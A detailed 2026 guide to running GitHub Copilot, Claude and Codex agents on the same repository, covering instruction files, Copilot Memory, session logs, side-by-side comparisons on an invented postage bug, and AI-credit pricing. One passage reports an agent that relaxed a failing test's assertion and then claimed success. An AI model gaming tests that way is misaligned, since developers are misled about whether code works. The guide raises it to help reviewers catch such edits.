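In February 2026, GitHub wrote that the three agents have "shared context, and shared memory". According to its list, they share the code and its history, issues and pull requests, Copilot Memory, and the repository's instructions and policies. For the postage bug, the code and old discussions are probably most useful, because an agent can find the faulty comparison, look up the commit that introduced it, and read the pull request where the team agreed on the ten-kilogram limit.

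Teams can also connect outside tools through MCP servers. The shop might connect its error tracker so that the agent can look up failed orders. For Copilot, an administrator adds the servers in the repository's settings. In July, GitHub (2026) applied the same configuration to Copilot code review, its automatic reviewer, which can use the tools only to read. GitHub's guide to Claude and Codex doesn't mention these settings, so Claude and Codex may not get the same tools as Copilot in the cloud. In the spring, GitHub (2026) made servers configured in VS Code available to Claude sessions there, but did not mention Codex.

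An agent on the developer's machine can also use local test results and terminal output, but a cloud agent has these only if the developer puts them in the issue or the prompt.

### Instruction files

An instruction file is a text file in the repository that the harness adds to the agent's prompt. It holds things that an agent would otherwise have to work out for itself. The web shop's file might look like this:

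```
# Project instructions
* Keep postage rules in `src/postage`. The checkout and the
  warehouse labels both use them.
* Store weights in grams.
* When you change a limit, test a value below it, at it and
  above it, then run `npm test -- postage`.
```

With the last rule in place, an agent that fixes the postage bug should test an order of 9.99 kg without a reminder from the developer. VS Code warns that agents may not follow instructions, so she still has to check that it ran the test.

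The agents look for different file names. The table combines VS Code's list with GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions*:

| File | Copilot on GitHub | Copilot in VS Code | Claude in VS Code | Codex in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| `AGENTS.md` | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| `CLAUDE.md` | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

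GitHub's list has no entry for Claude or Codex on GitHub.com. Both run in their makers' harnesses there, so they very likely read the same files as they do in VS Code.

This can spoil a comparison. A team that has used Copilot for years may keep all its rules in `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. If it then assigns the postage bug to all three agents, Copilot gets the rules, but the other two probably don't. Claude might store the weight in kilograms only because it never received the rule about grams.

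The easiest solution is to put the shared rules in `AGENTS.md` and include that file in `CLAUDE.md` with the line `@AGENTS.md`. hms-commander, a software project with instructions for both Claude Code and Codex, does this. Its contributors edit `AGENTS.md` whenever a rule applies to both agents. Copilot code review has also supported `AGENTS.md` since June (GitHub, 2026) and `CLAUDE.md` since July (GitHub, 2026).

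Rules for one part of a project are harder to share. Copilot and Claude can match rules to file patterns, such as every Python file in the tests folder, but each requires its own file format. Codex instead loads the `AGENTS.md` files from the top of the repository down to the folder where the session started, so a session that starts at the top will not load `tests/AGENTS.md` automatically.

The team should also commit an instruction file before testing it on several agents. A new worktree contains only committed files, and a cloud agent cannot read a file that exists only on someone's laptop.

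### Copilot Memory

Someone has to write and maintain an instruction file, but with Copilot Memory, which is still in preview, Copilot collects similar information as it works. It stores facts about a repository, such as build commands and coding conventions, and shares them with everyone who uses the feature there. Since May 2026 it has also stored personal preferences, such as a developer's preferred commit style (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Copilot applies these preferences across repositories, but only for that developer.

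GitHub (2026) explained the design with the example of a version number that appears in three files:

1. While reviewing a pull request, Copilot notices that a developer changed the number in all three files at once.
2. It calls a tool that stores the fact that the numbers must match, a reason for remembering it, and citations to the three lines of code.
3. When a later session starts in the same repository, GitHub adds the most recent memories to the prompt.
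4. Before using the fact, Copilot checks the cited lines. If they still support it, Copilot can store the fact again to renew its date. If they contradict it, Copilot can store a correction.

GitHub deletes any Copilot Memory entry that goes unused for 28 days. In March, entries expired after 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Now the timer may restart each time Copilot checks and uses an entry.

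The check in the fourth step is an instruction in the prompt, so it works only if the model follows it. To test this, GitHub planted false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. GitHub reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries. In another test, it included an unusually large number of memories from abandoned branches. A team that assigns each issue to three agents will often have such memories, because it will usually close at least two of the drafts unmerged, and Copilot may have stored facts while working on one of them.

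GitHub also ran a controlled comparison among its users, in which developers merged 90% of Copilot's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Copilot's code reviews received 77% positive feedback with memory and 75% without. The gain in merges is large enough to matter, but GitHub does not give the number of pull requests, and developers can merge code that later causes problems.

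Copilot stores facts about a repository only when used by someone with write access. Repository owners can read and delete these facts or turn the feature off. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) notes that turning it off does not delete existing facts. Asking Copilot to forget something only downvotes the entry, according to VS Code, and permanent deletion requires the settings page on GitHub. Users can delete their own preferences, and on company plans an administrator can also delete or export them.

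### Do Claude and Codex use the same memory?

GitHub's February announcement implies that Claude and Codex use Copilot Memory, but its more detailed documents do not support this. GitHub's guide to the feature lists only Copilot cloud agent, Copilot code review and Copilot CLI as users. In its notes on VS Code's February release, GitHub (2026) said that the same three share memory. VS Code's guide explains memory for the Copilot harness and the old Local harness but does not mention Claude or Codex.

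These omissions do not prove that Claude and Codex lack access to Copilot Memory, because GitHub's list also leaves out VS Code, where local Copilot sessions do use it. Still, Claude and Codex probably do not write to the memory, because storing a fact requires a special tool that GitHub has not described giving to Anthropic's or OpenAI's harness. They might be able to read it, since GitHub could add the stored facts to their prompts, but there is no good evidence that it does.

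A repository owner can check part of this by giving Claude a few tasks while keeping Copilot out of the repository, then seeing whether new facts appear on the settings page. Until GitHub clarifies this, any rule that all three agents must follow belongs in an instruction file.

In VS Code, Claude's "memory" is an instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, which the `/memory` command opens. If the developer commits what she and Claude write there, Copilot on GitHub can read it too. Copilot has a similar experimental option, which saves repository facts from local sessions in `.github/copilot-memories.jsonl` instead of GitHub's cloud. Only Copilot loads that file automatically, but a developer could ask Claude or Codex to read it.

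### What one agent sees of another's work

Suppose Copilot first tries to fix the postage bug by rounding the weights. This breaks the warehouse labels, so it undoes the change and corrects the comparison instead. Its commits may contain only the correction. When the developer later mentions @claude on the pull request, Claude can read the code and the discussion. Unless Copilot mentioned the rounding there, Claude will have no record of it and may well suggest it again.

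The failed attempt is in Copilot's session, and each harness keeps its own session state. GitHub does not describe any way for one company's agent to open another's session log. If the log contains something the next agent needs, the developer should put it in a comment.

When several agents work on the same issue, one that starts late might find another's solution and copy it, because their drafts appear on GitHub early and all three agents can read pull requests. GitHub does not say whether it prevents this. Starting the agents at the same time reduces the risk.

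### The session log and the commits

The "View session" button opens a log of what the agent did, and GitHub has offered it for Claude and Codex since the February launch. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot's log shows the agent's reasoning, the tools it used, and the session's length and token count. Developers can also read the log from the command line with `gh agent-task view --log`.

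If the developer sees Copilot going wrong, she can type a correction below the log, and Copilot will act on it after its current tool call. She can't do this with Claude or Codex, so she has to either stop the session, which keeps any commits the agent has already pushed, or wait for the draft and comment on it.

Anyone with access to the repository can read a Copilot cloud session, including the developer's prompts. On a public repository, that seems to mean anyone. The developer can archive a session to remove it from her list but cannot delete it, so it is safest to keep passwords out of prompts. GitHub states these rules only for Copilot, but it is sensible to assume they apply to Claude and Codex too. Company administrators can list sessions by agent, including Claude's and Codex's, and have an audit log that covers 180 days, according to GitHub.

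Copilot's commits credit the developer as co-author and carry a signature that GitHub displays as "Verified". Since March 2026, each commit message has also included a permanent link to the session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). A colleague who wonders next year about a line of postage code can find the commit that changed it and follow the link to see why.

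GitHub has not announced such links for Claude or Codex, and does not say who it lists as the author of their commits. Administrators can tell the two agents' actions apart in the audit log because each agent has its own app. For everyone else, the pull request is the best place to find the session.

In VS Code, by contrast, either the developer or an agent can make the commit, and the editor has been able to credit AI as the co-author since its February release.

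### Session sync and /chronicle

VS Code keeps a searchable history of Copilot sessions in a database on the developer's machine. It records her messages, the agent's answers, the files the agent touched, and any issues, pull requests or commits that came up. With `/chronicle`, which GitHub (2026) introduced as an experiment in the spring, she can search this history for earlier work on postage, for example, or have Copilot summarize the past day for a team meeting. In June, GitHub's *Gain insights across your agent sessions with /chronicle* (2026) announced that the search also covers sessions from Copilot cloud agent, code review and other programs.

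Session sync uploads the local history to her GitHub account so that she can search it from other devices. That month, GitHub (2026) announced that VS Code chats now synced automatically. By November, VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* described sync as experimental and off by default, so she should check its status in the Chat view before relying on it or assuming that nothing leaves her machine. VS Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* said in the spring that VS Code strips passwords and keys before uploading, but the November guide warns that the filter may miss some.

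A synced session stays private unless the developer shares it. Sharing lets people with access to the repository read the session but does not add it to their `/chronicle` searches. On company plans, an administrator has to allow sync, but this does not let the administrator read the sessions. If the developer turns sync off, earlier uploads stay on GitHub until she deletes them.

| Record | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
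|---|---|---|
| Commits | Anyone with access to the repository or a copy of it | As long as the team keeps the history |
| Issues and pull request comments | Anyone with access to the repository | Until someone deletes them |
| Copilot cloud session | Anyone with access to the repository | Users cannot delete it |
| Local Copilot session | The developer, unless she shares it | Until she deletes it |
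| Repository facts in Copilot Memory | People who use the feature in that repository | 28 days without use |

### Does the context stay with the repository?

In February, GitHub said its approach keeps context attached to the work, unlike agents that start from "stateless prompts". The claim is mostly fair for cloud sessions, because the issue, the draft, the review comments and the session log are all on GitHub, where a colleague can find them without asking the developer. But only the commits and files are part of the Git repository. If the shop moved its code to another hosting service, the links in Copilot's commits would still point to logs on GitHub.

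By default, the conversation from a local session stays with the Agent Host on the developer's machine, and nothing reaches the shared repository until she pushes her changes. Her colleagues then receive the code but not the requests or failed attempts that led to it. With Copilot, she can give them that history by turning on sync and sharing the session. VS Code's documentation describes session history and sync only for the Copilot harness, so local Claude and Codex sessions probably won't appear there.

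She can export a conversation from the Chat view as a file, but the file may contain secrets and will be tedious to read. For a small fix, it is better to ask the agent to summarise what it tried and why, check the summary, and put it in the pull request description. Her colleagues, and any agent she asks to continue the work, can read it there.

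## How can a developer compare several agents on the same task?

Since February, developers have been able to assign one issue to Copilot, Claude and Codex, wait for a draft pull request from each, then merge one and close the other two. They can also give the agents different jobs, so that one writes the change and another looks for faults in it. Newer tools in VS Code start competing attempts at the same time and can have another model judge them.

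### Three drafts from one issue

GitHub's announcements explain how to get the three drafts but not how to choose between them. The whole procedure might look like this:

1. The developer writes an issue that settles what the correct behaviour is. "Orders below 10 kg ship free; orders of 10 kg or more pay standard postage" is better than "Postage is wrong for heavy orders", which each agent could interpret differently.
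2. She selects all three agents in the issue's Assignees menu.
3. When all three have finished, she starts the automated checks on any draft where they are waiting for approval.
4. She reads and tests the three changes.
5. She merges one draft and closes the others.

Merging one draft pull request does not close the other two, so closing them is a separate last step that is easy to forget. A closed pull request keeps its code and comments, so the developer can return to it if the chosen fix turns out badly.

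When GitHub (2026) extended the preview to more plans, it recommended assigning several agents "to compare approaches". But each draft has its own page, and the announcement mentions no view that puts them next to each other. The developer can open three browser tabs, or have Git list the differences between two of the branches:

```
git fetch origin
git diff origin/first-agent-branch origin/second-agent-branch
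```

### An invented example

The following comparison is invented, including the results, so it is no guide to which agent is better. The shop's postage rule is a function called `shipsFree`, which the checkout and the warehouse labels both use. It contains the faulty comparison:

```
return grams <= 10000;
```

The basket page has its own copy of the rule, which the team has forgotten and the issue does not mention. The three agents submit these fixes:

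- **Copilot** changes `<=` to `<` in the shared function and adds a test at exactly 10 kg.
- **Claude** makes the same correction and adds three tests. It also finds the copy on the basket page and replaces it with a call to the shared function, then gives that function a longer name throughout the project.
- **Codex** leaves the shared function alone. It adds a line to the checkout that charges postage if the order weighs exactly 10,000 grams, and a test for that line.

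The developer writes nine test cases of her own, which test the checkout, the labels and the basket page each at 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 grams.

| | Copilot | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's existing tests | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Tests the agent added | 1 of 1 pass | 3 of 3 pass | 1 of 1 passes |
| Developer's nine cases | 8 pass | 9 pass | 7 pass |
| Size of change, without tests | 1 line in 1 file | 26 lines in 7 files | 1 line in 1 file |
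| Edge cases missed | Basket page at 10 kg | None found | Basket page and labels at 10 kg |
| Fit with existing code | Corrects the shared rule | Corrects the shared rule, but with an unneeded renaming | Works around the shared rule |

The first two rows are the same for every fix because the existing tests never covered an order of exactly 10 kg and each agent tested only what it had changed.

A passing test can also be misleading. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a workspace for agents, describes an agent that fixes a failing test and reports success, but has also relaxed the assertion that caught the bug. The developer should look at the changed test files first. New tests are usually harmless, but she needs to know why the agent edited any existing ones.

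The size of a change is also a poor guide on its own. Copilot and Codex each changed one line, but Codex's line leaves the shop with two conflicting rules. The next person to change the limit will probably forget to update one of them.

Claude's fix is the only complete one, but its renaming touches files her colleagues are editing. She could ask Claude to undo the renaming, but she picks Copilot's draft instead and comments, "@copilot Please make the basket page use shipsFree as well." After the new commit passes all nine cases and a colleague approves it, she merges Copilot's draft and closes the other two.

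She merged none of Claude's code, but she learned of the forgotten copy from Claude's draft. Rodriguez had this kind of benefit in mind when he recommended competing solutions. A single agent might also have found the copy if the issue had asked for a search for other copies of the rule.

### Different roles

The developer can also have one agent write the change and the others review it. GitHub suggests three roles. Suppose the shop now wants a different weight limit for each country, which is a larger change than the postage fix.

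- **Check the architecture.** One or more agents look at how the code divides into parts and how strongly the parts depend on each other, to find changes with unintended side effects. She might ask, "Which files decide whether an order ships free, and which of them would a limit per country affect?"
- **Look for edge cases.** Another agent tries to break the proposal. GitHub mentions mistakes in timing, when operations finish in an unexpected order, and assumptions that fail with more users or data. Here she could ask what happens if a customer changes the delivery country while the checkout is still calculating the postage.
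- **Propose the smallest compatible change.** A third agent looks for a way to add the limits without breaking code that already relies on the postage function.

GitHub does not assign the roles to particular agents or put them in order. It makes sense to ask about the architecture before any agent writes code, then have the second agent make the smallest change that works, and look for edge cases once the draft is finished.

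On GitHub, she can ask for the last of these in a comment on the pull request, such as "@claude Please look for orders that get the wrong postage. Reply with a list and don't change any code." Without the final sentence, Claude might push its own fix to the branch, because GitHub presents these mentions mainly as a way to request changes.

When the agents have different roles, the developer reads one change instead of three, plus some comments. She still has to check the comments, because an agent asked to find problems may report some that don't exist. The reviewing agents also start from an existing solution, so they may not propose a completely different one. Separate attempts are more informative when she is mainly unsure which design to use, while roles are better when she knows the design and is worried about mistakes.

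In August, GitHub (2026) added a smaller version of this idea to Copilot sessions in VS Code. The experimental command `/rubber-duck` asks a second model, rather than Anthropic's or OpenAI's agent, to point out missed details and edge cases. The name refers to the way programmers sometimes find their own mistakes by explaining their code to a rubber duck.

### Separate copies on one machine

Each cloud session has its own machine and branch, so competing attempts stay separate automatically. A developer running the agents locally needs a separate worktree for each one.

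Hoppe (2026) explains in *One Trunk, Many Branches* that when two agents share one folder, their tests run on a half-finished mixture of both changes, and afterwards nobody can tell which agent made which edit. Without knowing which edits belong to which agent, a developer can't compare their work.

In July, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions could all start in a worktree from the Agents window. VS Code releases that month also let a developer fork a chat, which copies the conversation up to a chosen point and continues it separately. If she likes an agent's analysis of the postage bug but wants to see two different fixes, she can fork the chat after the analysis.

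Worktrees start without the local settings files and installed packages that the main copy has, according to workmux's *Terminal-first workflow for parallel AI agents*. The makers of workmux, a tool that automates this setup, have a reason to stress the problem, but it is real. An agent that cannot run the tests because nobody installed the packages will look worse than it is. Worktrees also separate only the files, so if all three agents test against the same local database, one can delete an order that another is using.

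The developer can follow the attempts by opening them side by side in the Agents window, a feature GitHub (2026) released by early June. She drags a session from the list, Alt-clicks it or selects Open to the Side. Only one session is active at a time, and the terminal, file list and list of changes belong to that session. If she runs a test without checking which session is active, she may credit one agent with another's result.

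Three worktrees, each with its own installed packages, can take up a lot of disk space. In October, Microsoft added an experimental command, Chat: Open Worktree Cleanup, that lists inactive worktrees by size and deletes the ones the developer selects. The developer can restore a session later to recreate its worktree.

### Different agents in one session

Chats grouped in one VS Code session can now use different harnesses, through a preview feature announced in Microsoft's release notes of 4 November, *Visual Studio Code 1.145*. Before November, they all had to use the same one, so a developer who wanted Claude's opinion on Copilot's plan had to open a separate session. To use the feature, the developer turns on the setting `chat.agentHost.multipleChatProviders.enabled`, creates a session nested in the first one and picks another harness for it. Each chat's model and permissions can be changed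 without affecting the others.

Microsoft gives two examples: asking Claude to review a plan from Copilot, and giving Codex the same task as the first agent. For the review, Claude should work in the same folder as Copilot so it can see Copilot's files, and the plan has to be in a file or in the prompt. For the competing attempt, Codex needs its own worktree.

A nested session uses its parent's folder unless the developer changes it, so this default suits reviews better than competing attempts. According to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes, agents that do not support several working directories can only use the parent's folder. If the option to create a worktree is missing, the developer can start the competing attempt as a separate session.

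### Compare Models

Compare Models, which Microsoft added as a preview in October, does most of this set-up for the developer. The name is a little misleading, because it can compare harnesses as well as models. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.143* presents it as a way to run one task with several models, then compare and combine their solutions. In the Agents window, it works as follows:

1. The developer opens the model menu and selects Compare Models.
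2. She chooses two or more models. She can mix the Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses and set how much reasoning each model should do. Codex is available only with the experimental integration.
3. She enters one prompt, and all the attempts start together.
4. Each attempt runs in its own session. She can watch them side by side and open any worktree or list of changes.
5. If she wants, she selects a further model as the Judge. It evaluates the attempts and recommends one.
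6. She can then select Synthesize, which builds on the recommended attempt with ideas from the others.

The Judge produces a scorecard with the time and tokens that each attempt used. The developer can expand it to read the reasons for the verdict and the evidence from any validation. Time and tokens don't show whether the fix is right, so the evidence deserves most of her attention. In the invented example, a Judge that relied on the agents' own tests would have counted all three attempts as successes, while one that searched the project for other uses of the ten-kilogram limit could have found the basket page.

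Synthesize starts only when the developer asks for it. The result is a new change that none of the earlier tests covered. For the postage bug, it might combine Copilot's one-line correction with Claude's repair of the basket page, as she wants, but it might also include the renaming. She should run her nine cases again and read the result as carefully as the other attempts.

Version 1.144, released on 28 October, turned the feature on by default for most new sessions in the Agents window. It also extended comparisons to new projects, including repositories with no server copy or commits, because VS Code can give each attempt a snapshot of the current files. Developers can compare answers to a general question without opening a project, but Judge and Synthesize are then unavailable. Comparisons do not work in Dev Containers, the isolated development environments some teams use to give everyone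 the same tools.

Compare Models is quicker than assigning an issue on GitHub if one developer is choosing a fix alone. But the attempts stay on her machine until she pushes one, so her colleagues cannot see the ones she rejected. Assigning the issue is better when the team wants to discuss the choice.

### Letting an agent run the comparison

In November, Microsoft also let agents run the comparison. According to GitHub, after the developer turns on the experimental agent tools, an agent can find the available models, start a comparison, and read and summarise the results. She might write, "Try this fix with three models and tell me how the solutions differ."

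This saves some clicking, but her judgement matters most in the comparison's set-up and summary. She should name the models and the checks in her request, because the agent may otherwise choose ones that don't help answer her question. A good summary will show her the important differences, but it won't include a problem that every model overlooked, such as a forgotten second copy of the rule.

Developers can include Copilot Fusion in comparisons in the same release, described in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.146*. Such a comparison tests Fusion's choice of models rather than a particular model. The developer can see which models Fusion used by hovering over the effort level below a response.

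### Keeping the comparison fair

A comparison can go wrong before any agent has written a line. The attempts should start from the same commit. If a colleague merges a change to the postage code after Copilot starts but before Claude does, the two agents are working on different problems. Assigning all three at once makes this unlikely. To check, the developer can run the following command for each branch:

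```
git merge-base origin/main origin/agent-branch
```

Running `git merge-base main <branch>` on each agent's branch prints the latest commit that the branch shares with main. If the three results match, any differences between the branches should come from the agents.

The agents also need the same project rules and outside tools. For example, if only Copilot can look up failed orders in the error tracker, it has better information than the other two.

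GitHub does not say whether the developer can choose the agents' models when she assigns several agents at once. If the choice of model matters, she can instead start three separate tasks from the Agents tab with identical text.

To compare two models, a developer should run both in the Copilot harness. To compare two harnesses, she should run the same Claude model in Copilot and in the Claude agent. If both the model and the harness differ, she can still choose the better fix, but she won't know which one made it better.

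A developer should run the same checks on every attempt and write them before she reads the solutions. Otherwise she may test for the problems that the first agent happened to solve. She should also compare all the first drafts before she sends any agent a correction. To compare speed, she has to give the agents the same permissions, since an agent that waits for her to approve each command will take longer.

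A developer can use a comparison on one issue to choose a fix, but even a careful comparison isn't enough to choose an agent. The same agent can produce different code when it runs again, so Claude might miss the basket page on the second attempt and Copilot might find it. A team that wants to choose a regular agent should repeat the test on several of its own issues, including some difficult ones, and keep the results.

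### What the developer still has to do

The developer has to read the changes. Three versions of the postage fix take a few minutes to read, but if each agent changes 600 lines to add limits per country, she has 1,800 lines to read, in three different designs. Tests can shorten the work, because she can reject any attempt that fails them and read only the rest, though she should read in full whatever she merges. VS Code also helps a little. Since 2 December, she can choose which branch it compares an agent's work with, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.149*.

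For a large change, it's often better to compare plans first. The developer can ask each agent which files it would change and why, then choose one approach and have a single agent write it. Three short plans will show most of the differences in design, and she avoids paying for two complete changes she would throw away.

Merge conflicts are also still possible with worktrees. According to workmux, Git will report a conflict if the developer tries to merge changes that overlap. Competing fixes for one bug nearly always overlap. She can avoid this by merging only one draft and asking its agent to add anything she liked in the others.

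If a developer merges parts of two drafts herself, she has to decide what each conflicting line should become. Git also doesn't detect conflicts in meaning. For example, if she merges Claude's change renaming a function, and a colleague then merges a new page that still uses the old name, Git accepts both because they touch different lines, but the new page fails. She needs to run the tests again on the combined code, because no agent has tested it.

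## What does it cost to run several agents?

Giving one issue to three agents costs roughly three times as much as giving it to one. For a small fix, the total is still less than a dollar of AI usage at current prices. Larger tasks can cost several dollars. They cost less when Claude and Codex arrived on GitHub in February 2026, because every session then cost the same, however long the agent worked. Since June, the charge has depended on the model and the amount of text it processes.

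### One premium request per session

GitHub metered the more expensive parts of Copilot in premium requests. At launch, each agent session used one, so assigning the postage bug to all three agents used three.

GitHub (2025) had introduced this flat rate for its own agent the previous July. The rate didn't depend on the number of files or the difficulty of the task. But asking for changes to an existing pull request started a new session, so a request for one more test cost as much as the original fix. GitHub described this rule for Copilot, and follow-up comments to Claude and Codex presumably worked the same way.

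There were two exceptions. If a developer corrected Copilot mid-session, GitHub charged for the correction as well. Codex in VS Code used at least one premium request per prompt rather than per session.

According to GitHub, in the spring of 2026 Copilot Pro and Business included 300 premium requests per user each month, Enterprise included 1,000, and Pro+ included 1,500. Extra requests cost $0.04 each. A Pro subscriber could therefore assign 100 issues a month to all three agents if she asked for no changes and used her allowance for nothing else.

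### The change to AI credits

On 1 June 2026, GitHub replaced premium requests with AI credits (GitHub, 2026). Rodriguez explained that under the old system, a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and that GitHub had been covering much of the difference.

One AI credit is worth one US cent. GitHub counts the tokens in each category, multiplies them by the model's price and adds up the results:

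```
credits = 100 × tokens × price per million tokens / 1,000,000
```

Input tokens are what the harness sends to the model, and output tokens are what the model writes. Cached input is text that the model's provider has stored from an earlier step and can reuse at a lower price. Caching matters for agents because the harness resends much of the same material each time it calls the model. Some models also have a separate price for storing text in the cache.

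These are a few of the prices per million tokens in GitHub's *How model pricing works*, as of late November:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $1.75 | $0.175 | None | $14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $40.00 |

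Without caching, a session on Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as one with the same token counts on GPT-6 Luna. The choice of model can therefore affect cost far more than running three agents instead of one. Developers on paid plans get 10% off model costs when they use the Auto option, which lets Copilot choose the model, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. The discount covers Copilot's own agent. Claude and Codex also offer Auto, but GitHub does not list them as covered.

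The paid plans now include these amounts, according to GitHub:

| Plan | Monthly price | AI credits per month |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | 1,500 |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 |
| Copilot Max | $100 | 20,000 |
| Copilot Business | $19 per user | 1,900 per user, pooled |
| Copilot Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 per user, pooled |
| Copilot access | $0 or $10 per user | None |

The individual plans include more credits than their price would buy. GitHub first planned to give Pro subscribers $10 of credits for their $10, but customers asked whether that would last. GitHub then added a "flex allotment", which makes up 500 of the 1,500 credits in Pro. GitHub promises not to change the base credits but can change the flex allotment as models and their prices change.

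On the company plans, everyone draws on one pool, so a developer who often runs three agents can use credits her colleagues don't use. From June to August, existing customers received larger allowances of 3,000 credits per user on Business and 7,000 on Enterprise. A company that based its budget on summer usage lost more than a third of its allowance in September.

Enterprises without a Copilot subscription can use Copilot access, which is free for users with a GitHub Enterprise Cloud licence and costs $10 per user for others.

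Some individuals still use premium requests because GitHub let annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers keep the old system until their plans expire. But in June, GitHub raised the multipliers that make some models count as several requests.

### GitHub Actions minutes

GitHub charges Claude, Codex and Copilot cloud sessions to the account's GitHub Actions minutes as well as its AI credits, because the agent needs a machine to work on. Local sessions use no Actions minutes for the agent's work.

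Actions minutes are free for public repositories, and GitHub (2025) kept that rule when it revised its prices for 2026. For private repositories, they come out of a monthly allowance that the team also uses for its automated checks. Toolradar, a software comparison site, puts the allowance at 2,000 to 50,000 minutes depending on the GitHub plan, and the price of further minutes on a standard Linux machine at $0.006 each. At that rate, a session that ran for the full 59 minutes would cost about 35 cents. The allowance doesn't cover larger machines, so a team that chooses one for its agents pays from the first minute.

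The machine may have become cheaper for Copilot. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot cloud agent would move, no earlier than 28 September, to Sandbox, a type of temporary machine that GitHub bills by the second. In GitHub's example, ten minutes in a cloud sandbox cost $0.0216, about a third of the price of the same time on the standard Linux machine. GitHub did not say whether Claude and Codex would move too.

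### A worked example

Suppose the developer assigns the postage bug in a private repository, first to Claude alone and then to all three agents. The example uses these assumptions:

- Claude and Copilot both run Claude Sonnet 5. Codex runs GPT-5.3-Codex.
- Each first attempt uses 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, and takes ten minutes.
- Each follow-up comment starts a session that uses 30,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, and takes five minutes.
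- No input comes from the cache.

The token counts for the first attempt come from *Copilot AI Credits*, the Indiana Office of Technology's guide for state employees, which lists them as typical of an agent session. The token counts for the follow-up are a guess. The times fit *Billing*, GitHub's guide to its separate product for automated agent workflows, which gives one to 15 minutes for an agent job, plus about a minute and a half to set up the machine.

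Claude's first attempt costs 10 credits for input and 10 for output, and the follow-up costs another 10 in total. Codex's model has cheaper input but more expensive output, so its two sessions cost 22.75 and 10.85 credits.

| | Claude alone, one follow-up | Three agents, follow-up to Copilot only | Three agents, follow-up to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AI credits | 30 | 72.75 | 93.6 |
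| Value of the credits | $0.30 | $0.73 | $0.94 |
| Actions minutes | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| Minutes, if the allowance has run out | $0.09 | $0.21 | $0.27 |
| Premium requests under the old rule | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Price of those requests beyond the allowance | $0.08 | $0.16 | $0.24 |

The old rule also charged for Actions minutes, so that cost would have been the same.

Sending comments only to the best draft saves about 21 credits. If a Pro subscriber runs three agents on each issue and sends each agent a follow-up, the monthly allowance now covers 16 issues. The previous allowance of 300 premium requests would have covered 50. With Claude alone, the current allowance covers 50 issues instead of 150.

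These amounts are small compared with the cost of the developer's time. If she earns $60 an hour, one minute of her reading costs more than the credits for all six sessions. The two extra attempts may not give her better code, but for a bug of this size, the agents' price is little reason to avoid them.

Larger tasks cost more. Suppose rewriting the checkout takes two million input tokens, 1.8 million of them from the cache, and 60,000 output tokens on Sonnet 5. The cached input costs 36 credits, writing the other 200,000 input tokens to the cache costs 50, and the output costs 60, for a total of 146. Without caching, the same session would cost 460 credits. Three such attempts with caching cost $4.38, and a Pro subscriber's monthly allowance covers only three of these three-attempt comparisons. Under the old rule, the three attempts would have cost three premium requests, or 12 cents at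 the price of extra requests, which makes GitHub's complaint about absorbing costs plausible.

The example leaves out the cost of checking and reviewing the drafts. Running the team's automated checks on three pull requests instead of one uses three times as many Actions minutes. Copilot code review can cost more than the fixes. GitHub estimates that a review at the Balanced level, the default from 28 September, costs $1.50 on average, so reviewing all three drafts would cost about $4.50, plus Actions minutes. The Lite level averages $0.25. A developer can also save money by requesting a review only for the draft she intends to merge.

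In VS Code, the Judge and Synthesize steps of Compare Models each call a model again, so they should use credits on top of those used by the attempts.

### Budgets and limits

An individual who runs out of credits can upgrade, wait for the next month or set a budget for additional usage. She can rule out extra charges by creating a $0 "Bundled AI credits" budget and turning on "Stop usage when budget limit is reached". If she allows some spending, GitHub can alert her at 75%, 90% and 100% of the budget. GitHub may also impose its own cap on her extra spending, based on her past usage, her billing history and whether she has verified her account (GitHub, 2026).

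GitHub also recommends session limits to cap what a single agent task can spend. These would be useful in a comparison, because one agent that gets stuck could otherwise use up the credits meant for the other two. However, GitHub doesn't say in that recommendation whether the limits work for Claude and Codex.

Companies have more kinds of budget, and some of them don't stop anything by default. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* describes the checks that each request goes through:

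1. If the developer has reached her user-level budget, GitHub blocks the request. This budget covers her share of the pool as well as any extra spending, and it always stops her.
2. If the company's pool still has credits, the request uses those.
3. If the pool is empty, the company pays one cent per credit, provided its policy allows paid usage. GitHub then checks the budget for the developer's cost centre (a group that the company bills together), her organisation or the whole enterprise.

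The budgets in the third step block further requests only if an administrator has turned on "Stop usage when budget limit is reached", which is off by default. Otherwise, charges continue past the limit. The budgets don't include licence fees. In GitHub's example, 400 Business licences cost a company $7,600 a month, so a $5,000 enterprise budget allows a total bill of up to $12,600.

The user-level budget is the safest of these for a team that wants to experiment with several agents. A $20 limit would let a developer run three agents on each of 21 issues like the postage bug and send each agent a follow-up, and she could not exceed it by accidentally assigning a huge task.

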